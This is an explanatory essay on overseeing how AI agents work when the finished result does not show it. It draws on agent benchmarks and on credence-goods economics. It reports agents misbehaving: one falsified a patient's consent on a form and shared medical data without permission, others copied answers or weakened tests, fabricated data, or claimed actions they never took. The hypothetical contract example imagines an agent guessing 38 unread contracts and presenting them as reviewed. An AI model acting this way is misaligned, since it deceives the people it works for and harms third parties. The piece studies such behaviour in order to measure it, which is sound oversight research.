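# Overseeing how AI agents work when the result does not show it

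## What a finished result cannot show about how an AI agent worked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, search databases, run programs and send messages. Someone gives it a task in ordinary words, and it works step by step until the task is finished. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, do research and process documents. The person who set the task usually looks only at the final result, which is enough for many purposes. If the task was to write a program, for example, they can run it to see whether it works.

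Some facts about the work leave no mark on the product, though. An agent may deliver a correct report after reading files it should not have read, using far more computing than the job needed, or skipping a check that its instructions required. These facts, which concern how the agent worked rather than what it produced, are process properties. A customer or regulator cannot discover them by studying the result. Buyers faced the same problem long before AI. For example, they could not tell from the taste of a fish whether the boat that caught it had avoided harming dolphins.

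### The parts of a run

A run is one execution of a task, from instruction to finished result. The user, the person who wants the task done, sends the instruction to a model on the computers of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model is surrounded by ordinary software that engineers call a harness or scaffold. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, the harness lets a model act as an agent by processing inputs, managing calls to tools and returning results.

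The model cannot open a file by itself, so it writes a request, known as a tool call, that names a tool and gives details such as which file to read. The harness carries out the request and returns the contents as text to the model, which then writes its next request. Between requests, most current models also write reasoning text, in which they plan and compare options. Eventually the model stops calling tools and writes the result. The log is the stored record of the tool calls, inputs and outputs.

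Who sees all this depends on who runs each part of the system. The organisation that puts an agent to work, called the deployer, may run the harness itself or rent the whole agent from the provider.

| Part of the run | User | Deployer | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls and log | Seldom | Yes, if it runs the harness; otherwise whatever the provider passes on | Yes, for as long as it keeps them |
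| Reasoning text | A summary at most | A summary at most, and often a count of its length | Yes, for as long as it keeps it |
| Result | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row on reasoning text describes the big commercial services. A deployer that runs a freely downloadable model on its own machines is its own provider and can read everything. A regulator has no column because it sees only what one of the other parties hands over.

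### Fifty contracts, four runs

For example, a firm might want to know what it has agreed with its suppliers. It keeps the 50 contracts in one folder of a shared drive and its customer records elsewhere on the same drive. It rents an agent from a provider that hosts both the model and the harness, and it pays by the token, the unit of text (a short word or a piece of a longer one) that models process. The firm tells the agent to open each contract, stay inside the folder, leave the customer records alone, and return a table with one row per contract, listing the supplier, renewal date, notice period and cap on liability. Later that day, the firm receives a table with 50 rows.

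In the honest run, the agent lists the folder, opens the 50 files, notes the terms and compiles the table. Say this takes 500,000 tokens (the figures in this example are invented).

Now suppose that the agent also opened the customer records, perhaps to find the full legal name of a supplier who is a customer too. It found nothing useful and went back to the folder. Or suppose that it followed every instruction but the bill came to 800,000 tokens, because the model wrote pages of unnecessary reasoning or because the provider charged for text that no model wrote. Or suppose that it opened only 12 contracts, saw that they all followed the firm's standard template, and filled in the other 38 rows from the template and the file names, which give the supplier and the date of signing. It then delivered the table as a review of all 50. Those 38 suppliers did sign the standard terms, so every row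 is right.

All four runs end in the same table, character for character. Any test of the table alone, whether a lawyer or a program carries it out, will therefore give all four runs the same verdict. Adding randomness to the test does not help, because it would then flag the honest run exactly as often as the others. A perfect answer key does not help either, because it would confirm the same 50 correct rows for every run.

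The firm can learn a little more by checking the state of its systems as well as the table. Anthropic distinguishes what an agent writes at the end from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A booking agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome catches an agent that reports an action it never took, but it can't show whether the agent read a file, because reading a file doesn't change it. A drive that recorded every access would show this, but the firm would then be examining evidence about the run rather than the result.

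The argument depends on the tables being identical, and skipping work will often introduce errors. Suppose each of the 38 unopened contracts has a 2% chance of departing from the template. All 38 guesses are then right about 46% of the time (0.98 to the power 38). Otherwise at least one row is wrong, and the firm could find the error by rereading all 50 contracts, but it would then be redoing the agent's job by hand. If it checked five rows at random, it would find an error only about 7% of the time, and even then would not know whether the agent had skipped that contract or misread it. The firm could also plant a contract with an odd clause in the folder beforehand and see whether the clause appears in the table. None of these checks works for the customer records or the bill, because neither affects what the rows contain.

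### Goods that buyers cannot judge

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can judge by inspecting it before they pay, and wine as an example of an experience good, which they can judge only after drinking it. With a credence good, the buyer cannot judge the quality even after using it. The standard example is a car repair. The driver can tell whether the car runs, but if it does, the driver cannot tell whether the mechanic did more than it needed, and may not know whether the mechanic did the billed work at all. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk, which gives the driver evidence about the process that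 a running engine does not.

The contract review is partly an experience good and partly a credence good. If the notice period is wrong, the firm will discover it when it tries to leave the contract. But the firm cannot tell from the review, even after using it, whether the agent kept out of the customer records.

Dulleck and colleagues point out that the term covers two different situations. The driver does not know what the car needs, while the buyer of organic food or low-emission electricity knows what they want but cannot tell whether they got it. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, call products like organic food "label credence goods" and note that the familiar remedy of a second opinion has no obvious counterpart for them. A firm that uses an agent is in both situations at once. It does not know how many tokens 50 contracts ought to take, though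 a second agent doing the same job could give it a rough idea. It also wants its customer records left alone, and having a second agent redo the work would not show whether the first one complied.

### Who bears the harm, and who holds the record

Hidden flaws in how work is done differ in whom they harm. *Credence attributes*, a paper from the Australian state agency Consumer Affairs Victoria, separates hidden attributes that matter to the buyer, such as effects on health, from those that serve a public good, such as sustainable fishing, animal welfare or fair trade. The same division applies to how AI agents work, with one addition.

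When the agent skips the contracts, the harm to the buyer comes later, because this quarter's guesses were right. Suppose that next quarter a supplier has negotiated an automatic five-year renewal. The agent fills in the template's terms again, and the firm finds out after the deadline to opt out has passed. The padded bill harms the buyer immediately, but the firm has no way to notice the loss.

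Reading the customer records may not harm the firm. But the customers lose some privacy, and they are not party to the transaction and will probably never hear of it. A buyer who cares only about the table has no reason of its own to investigate, so regulators tend to end up overseeing properties like this.

How an agent worked can also matter because a law or a promise requires it to work in a certain way. A firm may have promised its customers that only billing staff would see their records, or its regulator may require a yearly review of every supplier contract. Failing to do so is a breach even if no one is ever harmed. Anthropic's guide includes a sample test for a customer-support agent handling a refund. The test checks that the refund went through and also requires a tool call that verifies the customer's identity. A refund to the rightful customer looks the same in the accounts whether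 or not the agent made that check. The same act can both break a promise to customers and harm them, as reading their records can.

The reason a property is hidden also matters, because in some cases the provider has the record and could disclose it if a contract or a law required it. Reasoning text is the clearest case. OpenAI states in *Reasoning models*, a 2026 guide for developers, that it does not expose the raw text. Customers can ask for a summary, and they can see how many reasoning tokens the model used, which they pay for at the output rate. Anthropic also returns a summary at most, on many models returns no reasoning text unless the customer asks, and charges the same either way. A reply in *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, calculates that a customer pays for about 3,300 tokens when a model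 uses 3,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 300-token answer. That customer can read about a tenth of the output it pays for.

Other properties cannot be verified even with access to the provider's files. The files cannot show whether the agent could have managed with fewer tokens, because that depends on a run that never took place. They also cannot show whether customer data went anywhere else after the agent read it, because the log of a run does not cover what happened afterwards.

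Sometimes a record could also have existed, but nobody made one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a log has to capture before anyone can check an agent against its rules, namely tool calls, external requests, file operations, database queries, approvals, and handoffs between agents. It describes a log that shows a call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. Its main formal point is that when a log leaves out a field on which a rule depends, it is undecidable whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. In the contract example, 50 entries reading "file opened", without file names, fit both the honest run and a run that opened one contract 50 times. It is easy to add file names to the log's format before the run, but the missing names can't be filled in afterwards. The record may also be scattered, since a request can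 pass from the user to an agent, then to an add-on skill, a tool and an outside service, and a log kept at one of these points may not show who started the request.

### Whether the process matters when the result is right

How an agent reached its result often does not matter. Anthropic's engineers conclude that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Test designers are commonly inclined to check that an agent took particular steps in a particular order, but the engineers found such tests too rigid, because agents regularly reach good results by routes the designers had not thought of. In one of their examples, the model Opus 4.5 discovered a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. It failed the test as written but found a better solution for the traveller.

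Lawyers have argued over a broader version of this for decades. Kysar (2004), in *Preferences for Processes*, traces a distinction between product and process through trade law, food regulation and the law of commercial speech. Its defenders hold that buyers and regulators should ignore how a producer made something unless it shows in the product itself. They worry that rules about process lead to needless alarm, disguised protectionism, or meddling in how other countries run their affairs. Howse and Regan report that the distinction became conventional wisdom in trade law after the Tuna/Dolphin reports, even though governments never adopted them. Those reports concerned American restrictions on tuna from fisheries that killed dolphins. Kysar finds the distinction "far too thin and formalistic". People care about harm to workers, animals and the environment, even when the product works perfectly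 well.

For agents, the outcome-only view seems right when a rule about steps is merely a means to a good result and someone can check the full result with reasonable effort. "Open each contract" is such a rule, and the firm could drop it if it were going to reread all 50 contracts anyway. But the firm had the agent do the review to avoid rereading them, so its only reason to trust the rows it does not check is that the agent read the contracts behind them. If the agent guessed and the table happened to be right, the firm would not have that reason, or any reason to trust the next table. The rule about customer records was never a means to a good table, so the table's quality does not excuse a breach.

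In the airline example, the loophole was better for the traveller, but the policy belonged to the airline. Judging the result only by whether it was better for the user ignores the airline's interests. The same engineers also saw their model Claude gain an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the history of changes left over from earlier attempts. Anthropic tells developers to read the full records of their test runs as well as the scores.

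Checking how an agent worked can expose private data. A log detailed enough to show what the agent read may contain the text of 50 confidential contracts, and in the bad run some customer records as well, and every inspector who opens the log can see them. Nian and colleagues accept that privacy limits what evidence anyone can collect and keep. A firm probably does best with a few procedural rules that it is willing to pay to enforce. If it writes every office habit into the instruction, it will get clumsier agents and a long list of breaches that nobody needs to act on.

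## How often correct results conceal broken procedures

The example of the 50 contracts is imaginary. To find out how often real agents reach a right result in a wrong way, a researcher needs tasks with known answers, written rules for doing them, and a full log of every run. Companies rarely publish logs of their customers' work, so most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks that many models attempt under similar conditions. A benchmark's builders can usually see everything the agent did, so they can grade the result and the procedure separately and count the runs in which the result passes but the procedure fails.

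In 2026, several teams published counts of what share of correct results concealed a procedural violation, meaning a breach of a rule about how to do the task. The share ranged from 0% to 83%, depending on the team and the model. Much of that spread comes from what each team counted.

### Patient advocates that skip consent

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulated the work of patient advocates, who help patients get equipment, appointments or insurance cover after a clinician has recommended care. Expert advocates specified the parties, required outcomes and prohibited actions for 47 real, de-identified cases from a care-advocacy platform. A language model then turned each case into a simulated world of clinics, insurers and suppliers. A program confirmed that each world had at least one safe route that achieved all the required outcomes, so no agent had to break a rule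 to succeed.

The simulation software checks each action as the agent takes it. A run passes only if the agent achieves every required outcome and does nothing the case prohibits. The agent must also have the necessary permission whenever it does something protected, such as sending a patient's records to a clinic, and every fact it uses in an action, message or form must come from a source it has already confirmed.

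Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Agents reached all the required outcomes in 921 runs, but broke at least one rule in 254 of them (28%). A patient in one of these 254 runs would get the right walker or appointment and have no reason to suspect that a rule had been broken. The most common fault was missing permission, in 164 runs, followed by acting without evidence in 126 and prohibited actions in 88, with some runs in more than one group. Across all runs, 82% of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent, and the largest group was exchanges of patient information without it.

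In one case, a man wanted a mobility scooter through Ohio Medicaid, and he agreed to let Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 contact his primary care office. The agent then ticked a box on a form certifying that he had reviewed when this authorisation would end and how to revoke it, though it had never discussed either with him. Later it booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and member number, and said he had signed a consent for the visit, although his consent covered only the primary care office. All 16 runs that achieved every intended outcome in this case falsified the patient's authorisation on the same form.

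Claude Opus 5 finished the most cases, reaching all outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but it broke a rule in 36% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra finished only 53.9% but broke a rule in 14% of those. The share of successful runs with a violation also rose with difficulty, from 11% on light cases to 24% on standard ones and 45% on hard ones. Part of that rise probably comes from having more chances to break a rule, because the difficulty score counts the permissions an agent has to obtain.

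Agents in these runs mostly did not break rules to save effort. Successful runs with a violation took 80 steps on average, against 56 for clean ones. When the same model produced both kinds of run on the same case, the run with the violation was shorter in only a third of the pairs. Agents also tended to miss the same permission each time they attempted a case. Ignorance of the rule explains some of these failures but not all. Agents opened an available guide on consent in 76% of runs, yet on average 29% of those runs still had a permission failure, against 39% of the runs where the guide was not opened. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that persist with a task when a rule stands in the way, similarly reports that agents had weighed the conflict in writing in 75% of the violations that a judge model examined.

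Vasudevan and colleagues then gave two models a route that the software had already checked. The share of runs that met all four conditions rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The run counts in the appendix imply that the share of successful runs with a violation fell from 22% to 6% for Gemini and from 16% to under 1% for Muse Spark. The team concludes that these models' main problem is finding a route, since they can usually follow one. But the route also specified whom to ask for consent and when, so the experiment equally shows how well agents follow a complete checklist. To write such a checklist for every task, a firm would have to do much of the work it wanted to delegate. Looser guidance also helps, but less. On simulated telephone-company support, *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that a standard agent reached a correct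 result with a correct procedure in 17.5% of runs, compared with 56.2% when software guided the agent through the workflow.

Reducing the models' reasoning had the opposite effect. At the lowest reasoning setting, Muse Spark reached every outcome in 44.0% of runs, down from 52.5%, but the share of runs that met all four conditions fell from 44.0% to 17.0%. By the same run counts, 61% of its successes concealed a violation, up from 16%. A deployer that reduced reasoning to save money and checked only results would have seen only a modest decline.

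No language model decides the grades in this benchmark, so the 28% is more reliable than most of the figures below. But a language model translates the agent's written requests into the operations that the software checks, and the team did not measure the accuracy of these translations on the graded runs.

### Customer service and the length of the rulebook

τ-bench is an older benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online shop. It scores mainly the final state of the database. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, ran three models on it and regraded the runs on four axes. Utility is the benchmark's own measure of whether the agent completed the task. Efficiency covers time, tokens and redundant tool calls. Interaction quality concerns how well the agent served the customer, including whether it respected their stated wishes and answered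 their questions. Procedural integrity has four parts: whether the agent's actions followed the company's policy, whether it described that policy correctly, whether it did what it said it did, and whether it reported data accurately. A success counted as corrupt if it failed any part of procedural integrity, ignored the customer's wishes or left a question unanswered.

By this standard, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt in each setting. For Kimi-K2-Thinking the share was 56% in the shop and 38% at the airline, and for Mistral-Large-3 it was 76% and 78%. In the shop, Mistral had a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi, 68% to 61%, but Kimi led 27% to 16% when corrupt successes were removed.

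The models also failed in different ways. At the airline, GPT-5's most common fault was taking actions that the policy did not allow, and it sometimes promised an action, got the customer's confirmation and never made the tool call. Kimi mostly misdescribed the policy. Mistral made up flight details and got refund sums wrong. A careful customer could catch a wrong refund sum because it appears in the conversation. So some of the failures Cao and colleagues count are bad results that the benchmark's score did not reflect, rather than hidden faults in the procedure.

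GPT-5 judged the runs, including its own. The team read all 131 corrupt successes at the airline and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. This is good evidence that the judge raised few false alarms, but it does not show how many violations the judge missed. The team also found faults in the benchmark. Some tasks left out legitimate ways of helping the customer, and the simulated customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, before the agent could carry it out.

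Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) report the highest share of correct runs with broken procedures in *Willful Disobedience*. At Microsoft Research, they built AgentPex, a tool that uses a language model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of checkable rules and compare each run with the list. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, AgentPex found a procedural violation in 48 of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs that had earned a perfect score (83%).

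That figure should be discounted for two reasons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and is several generations old, and many of the violations were formal. In 449 of the 723 violations in the Claude runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The instructions prohibited this, but it would not bother a customer. In 11 others, the agent did arithmetic in its text instead of using a calculator tool, including one correct sum, "$248 + $259 = $507". In one run, the agent cancelled exactly the two duplicate flights that a customer had asked it to cancel. AgentPex marked it down for remarking that the new itinerary made more sense and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. The requirement to look them up again came from a plan that AgentPex's own model had written.

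The tool does pick up serious violations. OpenAI's o4-mini never wrote text and called a tool in the same message, but seven times it skipped a required identity check before changing an account. Claude had far more violations than o4-mini, but most companies would worry more about the skipped identity checks.

For *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, with rules taken from American regulations instead of a company's instructions. They tested seven models. Of 840 runs, 582 had the correct result, and 466 of those (80%) failed the process check. In one banking task, a customer reports an unauthorised transaction orally. If the bank wants written confirmation, Regulation E requires it to tell the customer at that point and give an address for sending it. Two agents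 can file identical disputes even if only one of them told the customer this.

These violations seem more serious than AgentPex's, but the measurement is less reliable than the legal citations suggest. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the rules applied to each task. Of the 466 failures, 329 rest on a language model's judgment alone, which agreed with a human expert 88% of the time on a set of 120 runs. The results also depend heavily on the scoring rules. For GPT-5.4, 21% of runs passed on both result and process when the harness filed the final form, but under 1% did when the agent filed it. When Yu and colleagues removed the checks specifically about who files the form, the pass rate for agent-filed runs rose to 18%.

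### Answers that agents looked up

One common way for an agent to pass a coding test improperly is to find the answer instead of working it out. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks at the data company Scale AI. They call a pass unearned if it does not reflect the ability the task was supposed to test. Some unearned passes are also violations, meaning there is evidence that the agent knowingly used a specific way around the task and that this affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. Language-model judges applied these labels, and a second judge challenged each of the first judge's verdicts.

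The 14 listed kinds of violation include copying a reference solution, weakening the tests, and presenting a failed tool call as a success. In one run, a weather service returned an error, and the agent supplied temperatures anyway and attributed them to Japan's meteorological agency. A run can also pass undeservedly without a violation, for example when the agent puts the requested tests in the wrong file.

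The rates vary widely between models and between benchmarks. In SWE-Bench Pro, agents have to fix problems in real software projects, and in some tasks the official fix was still in the project's version history. Among the passed tasks that the team compared, the share with a violation was 24% for Claude Opus 4.7, 73% for the later Claude Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it was 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex, 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and then 0% for GPT-6 Astra. On MCP Atlas, which tests the use of outside tools, no model exceeded 4%.

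Luo and colleagues warn against reading the recent drop as better behaviour. The models ran with different harnesses and different access to the network and the version history, so some may have had less opportunity to misbehave. The newest models also passed fewer tasks, although for the two Fable models this explains only about seven points of the drop. In a small human check, two authors labelled 39 runs and agreed on 31. The judges matched them on all 31, but this comparison leaves out the eight runs that people found hard to classify.

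A customer also has reason to read these rates differently from the consent failures. Most employers would want an engineer who finds the right fix in a project's own history to apply it. It is a violation here because the benchmark measures whether the agent can write the fix itself. The result can still mislead a buyer about future work, as the guessed contract terms did. In one task, three models passed by downloading a published description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. After the team blocked the network, each model tried three more times, and one of the nine attempts passed.

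### Why the figures differ so much

| Study | Correct results examined | Share with a violation | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudevan and colleagues | 921 runs by 14 models | 28% | Software, action by action |
| Cao and colleagues | Successes of 3 models in 2 settings | 27% to 78% | GPT-5 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 58 runs by 1 model | 83% | GPT-5 mini |
| Yu and colleagues | 582 runs by 7 models | 80% | Fixed checks and a language model |
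| Luo and colleagues | Passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 6 models | 0% to 73% | Language models |

The share of runs with at least one violation is hard to interpret without knowing how many rules the agent had to follow. For the airline, AgentPex extracted 68 rules about what the agent writes and 36 about the order of its steps. If an agent followed each of these 104 rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 65% of its runs would contain a violation (1 minus 0.99 to the power 104). Real violations are not independent, and some of the rules overlap, but the arithmetic shows how an agent that nearly always follows each rule can still break at least one in a large share of its runs.

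Researchers also disagree about where a violation begins. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives separate marks for the result, the procedure and the evidence. An agent that fixes code correctly but never tests the version it submits keeps its mark for procedure but loses the one for evidence. An agent that tries to write to a protected file loses the mark for procedure, even if it later delivers a correct, tested fix. Luo and colleagues require proof that the agent acted knowingly, while Vasudevan and colleagues do not consider intent. Intent makes little difference to a patient whose records went to the wrong clinic, but it matters more to a developer who has to decide whether to rewrite the instructions or retrain the model.

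### Which violations do harm

None of the headline percentages weights violations by harm. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their pass mark treats every violation as equally disqualifying, and Sharma and colleagues warn that developers will stop reading alerts if stylistic slips are mixed in with security failures. Sending medical details to a clinic without consent harms the patient immediately. Skipping an identity check does no damage when the caller is the real customer, as in these simulations, but the same habit would let an impostor in. A bank customer who isn't told that the bank needs written confirmation may not send it.

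Some violations leave no trace in the product. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay inside the limits of an assignment, reports that an automatic check of the results missed 331 of 558 violations. In 46 of those, the agent had obtained protected information through a forbidden action and then left it out of what it submitted. An agent that opens customer records and finds nothing it can use would also leave no sign of this in its submission.

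A firm or regulator would learn more from a separate violation rate for each rule it cares about than from one pooled percentage, because a regulator can act on a specific finding such as "shared patient information without consent".

### From benchmarks to real work

Benchmark rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary tasks, since benchmark builders choose work with many rules and many ways to fail. The 47 patient-advocacy cases all come from one platform, and nearly half are in the hard group. Nobody has graded human advocates on these cases, and people who arrange care under time pressure may well skip consents too. But a benchmark catches only the violations its builders anticipated. Vasudevan and colleagues left 134 rules of conduct out of the grade because checking them would have required a judgment about the conversation.

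Two studies from 2026 examine real programming work. One of them, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, covers 20,574 sessions between developers and agents. In 10.2% of the episodes where agent and developer were at odds, the agent had gone beyond the request. Some agents, for example, treated a question about the code as permission to change it. The developer can at least see unrequested code in the files and undo it.

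*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared the instruction files that developers write for coding agents with 6,541 changes that agents made in 268 projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply between those they followed consistently and those they almost never followed. The split may look sharper than it is because the typical instruction applied to only three of the changes.

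Voria and colleagues could check whether agents followed an instruction only if doing so left evidence in the files, and many instructions did not meet that condition. They started with 8,726 explicit, concrete instructions. A language model classified a quarter of these as leaving no evidence, and in the sample that the researchers reviewed by hand the share was about half. Instructions about building and running the software were the hardest to check, and their number fell from 767 to 189. For example, "Run the linter" (a program that scans code for common mistakes) is a clear instruction, but the finished code does not show whether the agent ran it. Checking such instructions in live deployments would require logs, which is much of the argument for log analysis.

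## What the economics of credence goods predicts

Unlike the agents in these benchmarks, which had nothing to sell, a commercial provider earns money from every run, so it may profit from doing less than it promised, doing more than the task needs, or billing for work it did not do. Economists have studied the same temptations in doctors, mechanics and taxi drivers since the 1970s and have worked out which rules remove them.

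### From Nelson's categories to a single model

The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods from experience goods in 1970. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods. Schwarz (2020), in the lecture slides *Credence Goods*, quotes their central observation that a person who hires an expert can evaluate "only the results and not the procedure". Darby and Karni also considered how much fraud a seller would choose. A garage that recommends extra work earns more from customers who accept it but loses more customers to other garages. In their account, the garage keeps adding work until adding more would no longer raise its expected profit.

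Over the next three decades, economists built models that seemed to contradict one another. In some, sellers cheated every customer. In others, they cheated only some, or treated everyone honestly but built the wrong amount of capacity. Dulleck and Kerschbamer traced much of the disagreement to an assumption that many of these economists had left unstated. Each had assumed either that buyers could prove what work the seller had done or that the seller had to fix the problem, but not both. That choice determined which kind of fraud could appear in the model.

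Their own model, published in 2006, covers all these cases. A buyer has a problem and does not know whether it is big or small. The seller finds out by diagnosing it and then gives one of two treatments. The expensive treatment fixes either problem, and the cheap one fixes only the small problem. In their example, a car that won't run needs either oil or a new engine. The seller can cheat in three ways:

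- undertreatment, which is adding oil when the car needs an engine;
- overtreatment, which is replacing the engine when the car needed oil;
- overcharging, which is adding oil and billing for an engine.

Only undertreatment leaves the buyer with a car that doesn't run.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer make four main assumptions and then drop them to see what goes wrong. First, customers are similar, so they all have the same chance of a big problem and value a solution equally. Second, customers are committed to the seller who diagnoses them, as when a mechanic has already taken the gearbox apart and a second mechanic would have to start again. Third, under liability, a seller cannot give the cheap treatment to someone who needs the expensive one. Fourth, under verifiability, the buyer can observe and prove which treatment the seller gave, so the seller cannot charge for a new engine after only adding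 oil.

Liability therefore rules out undertreatment, and verifiability rules out overcharging. Neither directly rules out overtreatment, but the right prices remove the motive for it. The paper proves that when customers are similar and committed, either liability or verifiability is enough for the market to eliminate harmful fraud at no cost.

### The standard example, step by step

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), a study of language models as expert sellers, works through the credence goods model with numbers that Dulleck and colleagues chose for a laboratory experiment. The buyer's problem is equally likely to be big or small, and a solution is worth 10 to the buyer. The expensive treatment costs the seller 6 and the cheap one 2. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6, while a seller without customers gets nothing. Four sellers compete for four buyers and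 post whole-number prices before anyone knows which treatment each buyer needs.

With neither liability nor verifiability, a seller can charge the higher of its two posted prices whichever treatment it provides. The cheap treatment costs it 4 less, so it always provides that one and charges the higher price. Buyers foresee this. Half of them have a small problem and get a solution worth 10, and the other half get nothing, so a buyer expects 5 minus the price. That beats staying out only if the price is at most 3.4, or 3 in whole numbers. Sellers undercut one another down to 3 but no further, because at 2 they would only cover their costs. The buyer expects 2 and the seller earns 1, a joint gain of 3.

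Honest treatment would produce twice as much. It costs the seller 4 on average and always yields a solution worth 10, which leaves 6 for the buyer and seller to share. The other 3 is lost because each buyer with a big problem goes without a solution worth 10 so that the seller can save 4.

Now add verifiability. The seller has to charge the price of the treatment it gave, so it prefers whichever treatment has the larger margin, meaning price minus cost. There are three kinds of price list:

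- If the expensive treatment has the larger margin, every buyer gets it. The lowest price that still earns the seller something is 7, which leaves the buyer with 10 − 7 = 3.
- If the cheap treatment has the larger margin, every buyer gets that. Its lowest profitable price is 3, and the buyer expects 5 − 3 = 2.
- If the margins are equal, the seller earns the same either way and has no reason to lie. At prices of 3 and 7 the margin is 1 on both treatments. The buyer always gets a solution, pays 5 on average and keeps 5.

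Sellers who earn the same margin on every treatment lose no money by being honest, so buyers choose them and the other sellers lose their customers. This result depends on a small assumption, that sellers who earn the same either way give the right treatment.

With liability instead, the seller must solve the problem but can still charge either posted price, so it always charges the higher one. Buyers know this and compare sellers on that price alone. Overtreatment would raise the seller's costs without raising its income, so the seller gives the cheapest treatment that works, at an average cost of 4. Competition brings the price down to 5. The seller makes 3 on a small problem and loses 1 on a big one, which averages 1, and the buyer again keeps 5. Every buyer with a small problem pays for the bigger treatment without getting it, but they knew the price in advance, and it works like insurance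 against having the big problem.

| Rule in force | Price paid | Problems solved | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | Small ones only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Verifiability | 3 or 7, by treatment | All | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Liability | 5 | All | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Buyers get the whole improvement only because sellers compete. Where each buyer faces a single seller, Dulleck and colleagues calculate prices of 6 and 10 under verifiability and a price of 8 under liability. Treatment is still efficient, but the seller keeps 4 of the 6. With neither remedy and no competition, the market disappears. No buyer will pay more than 3, which would leave the seller a margin of 1, and the seller has an alternative worth 1.6 in their model.

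### How fragile the result is

The margins on the two treatments have to be equal in money, not in percentage. A seller who adds 50% to the cost of each treatment charges 3 and 9, earns 1 on the cheap one and 3 on the expensive one, and so recommends the expensive one to everybody. Under verifiability alone, any gap between the margins leads the seller to recommend the more profitable treatment to everybody. With both verifiability and liability, the prices don't have to be set as exactly. Prices of 4 and 6, for example, make the cheap treatment more profitable, but liability prevents the seller from giving it to someone who needs the expensive one.

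Buyers must also know what each treatment costs the seller, or they cannot tell whether a price list is honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer admit that this is a very strong assumption. It seems especially strong for AI, where a customer can see the price of a token but usually not what it costs the provider.

Their model predicts that a garage will be honest if a car needs either a fuse or an engine, the customer can see which one was replaced, and nobody pays unless the car runs. Many drivers would still expect the garage to sell them an engine when they need only a fuse. The authors explain that honesty would require the garage to earn as much on the fuse as on the engine, and customers would regard that as a scandalous price for a fuse. A garage with a full order book has less reason to cheat, because an unnecessary engine takes up hours that it could sell to someone else. The authors therefore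 suggest choosing an expert with a long queue. By the same reasoning, a provider with idle chips has more to gain from needless computation than one that is turning customers away.

Commitment matters most when a seller charges one price for everything. Buyers with small problems then subsidise buyers with big ones, and a rival can attract them by offering only the cheap treatment at a lower price. With the numbers above, and prices free to take any value, the market can split like this if a second diagnosis costs less than 2. Buyers with big problems then pay for two diagnoses. A customer of AI agents can often send the same task to another provider, so a provider that charges a flat price per task may attract the hard tasks and lose the easy ones. Verifiability avoids this because prices can follow costs.

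When customers differ and the seller has market power, the seller may charge a high price for careful diagnosis and sell the expensive treatment at a discount, with little diagnosis, to customers who probably have a big problem. Some of those customers then get the expensive treatment when a cheaper one would have been enough.

In practice, neither liability nor verifiability is complete. A bad repair may hold for months. A warranty long enough to catch it also covers breakdowns the mechanic did not cause and gives the driver less reason to look after the car. A driver who asks for the old part has to recognise it and know that it came from their own car. Similarly, a wrong notice period in the contract table may not surface for years, and a customer who receives a log from the provider has to trust that it describes the right run. The model also has only two problems and two treatments.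 *Equilibrium Information in Credence Goods* (Liu and Ma, 2022) uses a more general model, in which the buyer's possible loss varies continuously.

### The three frauds in an agent's work

All three frauds have counterparts in the work of AI agents.

| Fraud | What the provider or agent does | In the review of 50 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | Skips steps or uses a cheaper model, and the result falls short | Guesses the terms of contracts that depart from the template |
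| Overtreatment | Uses more computation than the task needs | Writes pages of unnecessary reasoning |
| Overcharging | Bills for computation that did not happen | Adds tokens that no model wrote |

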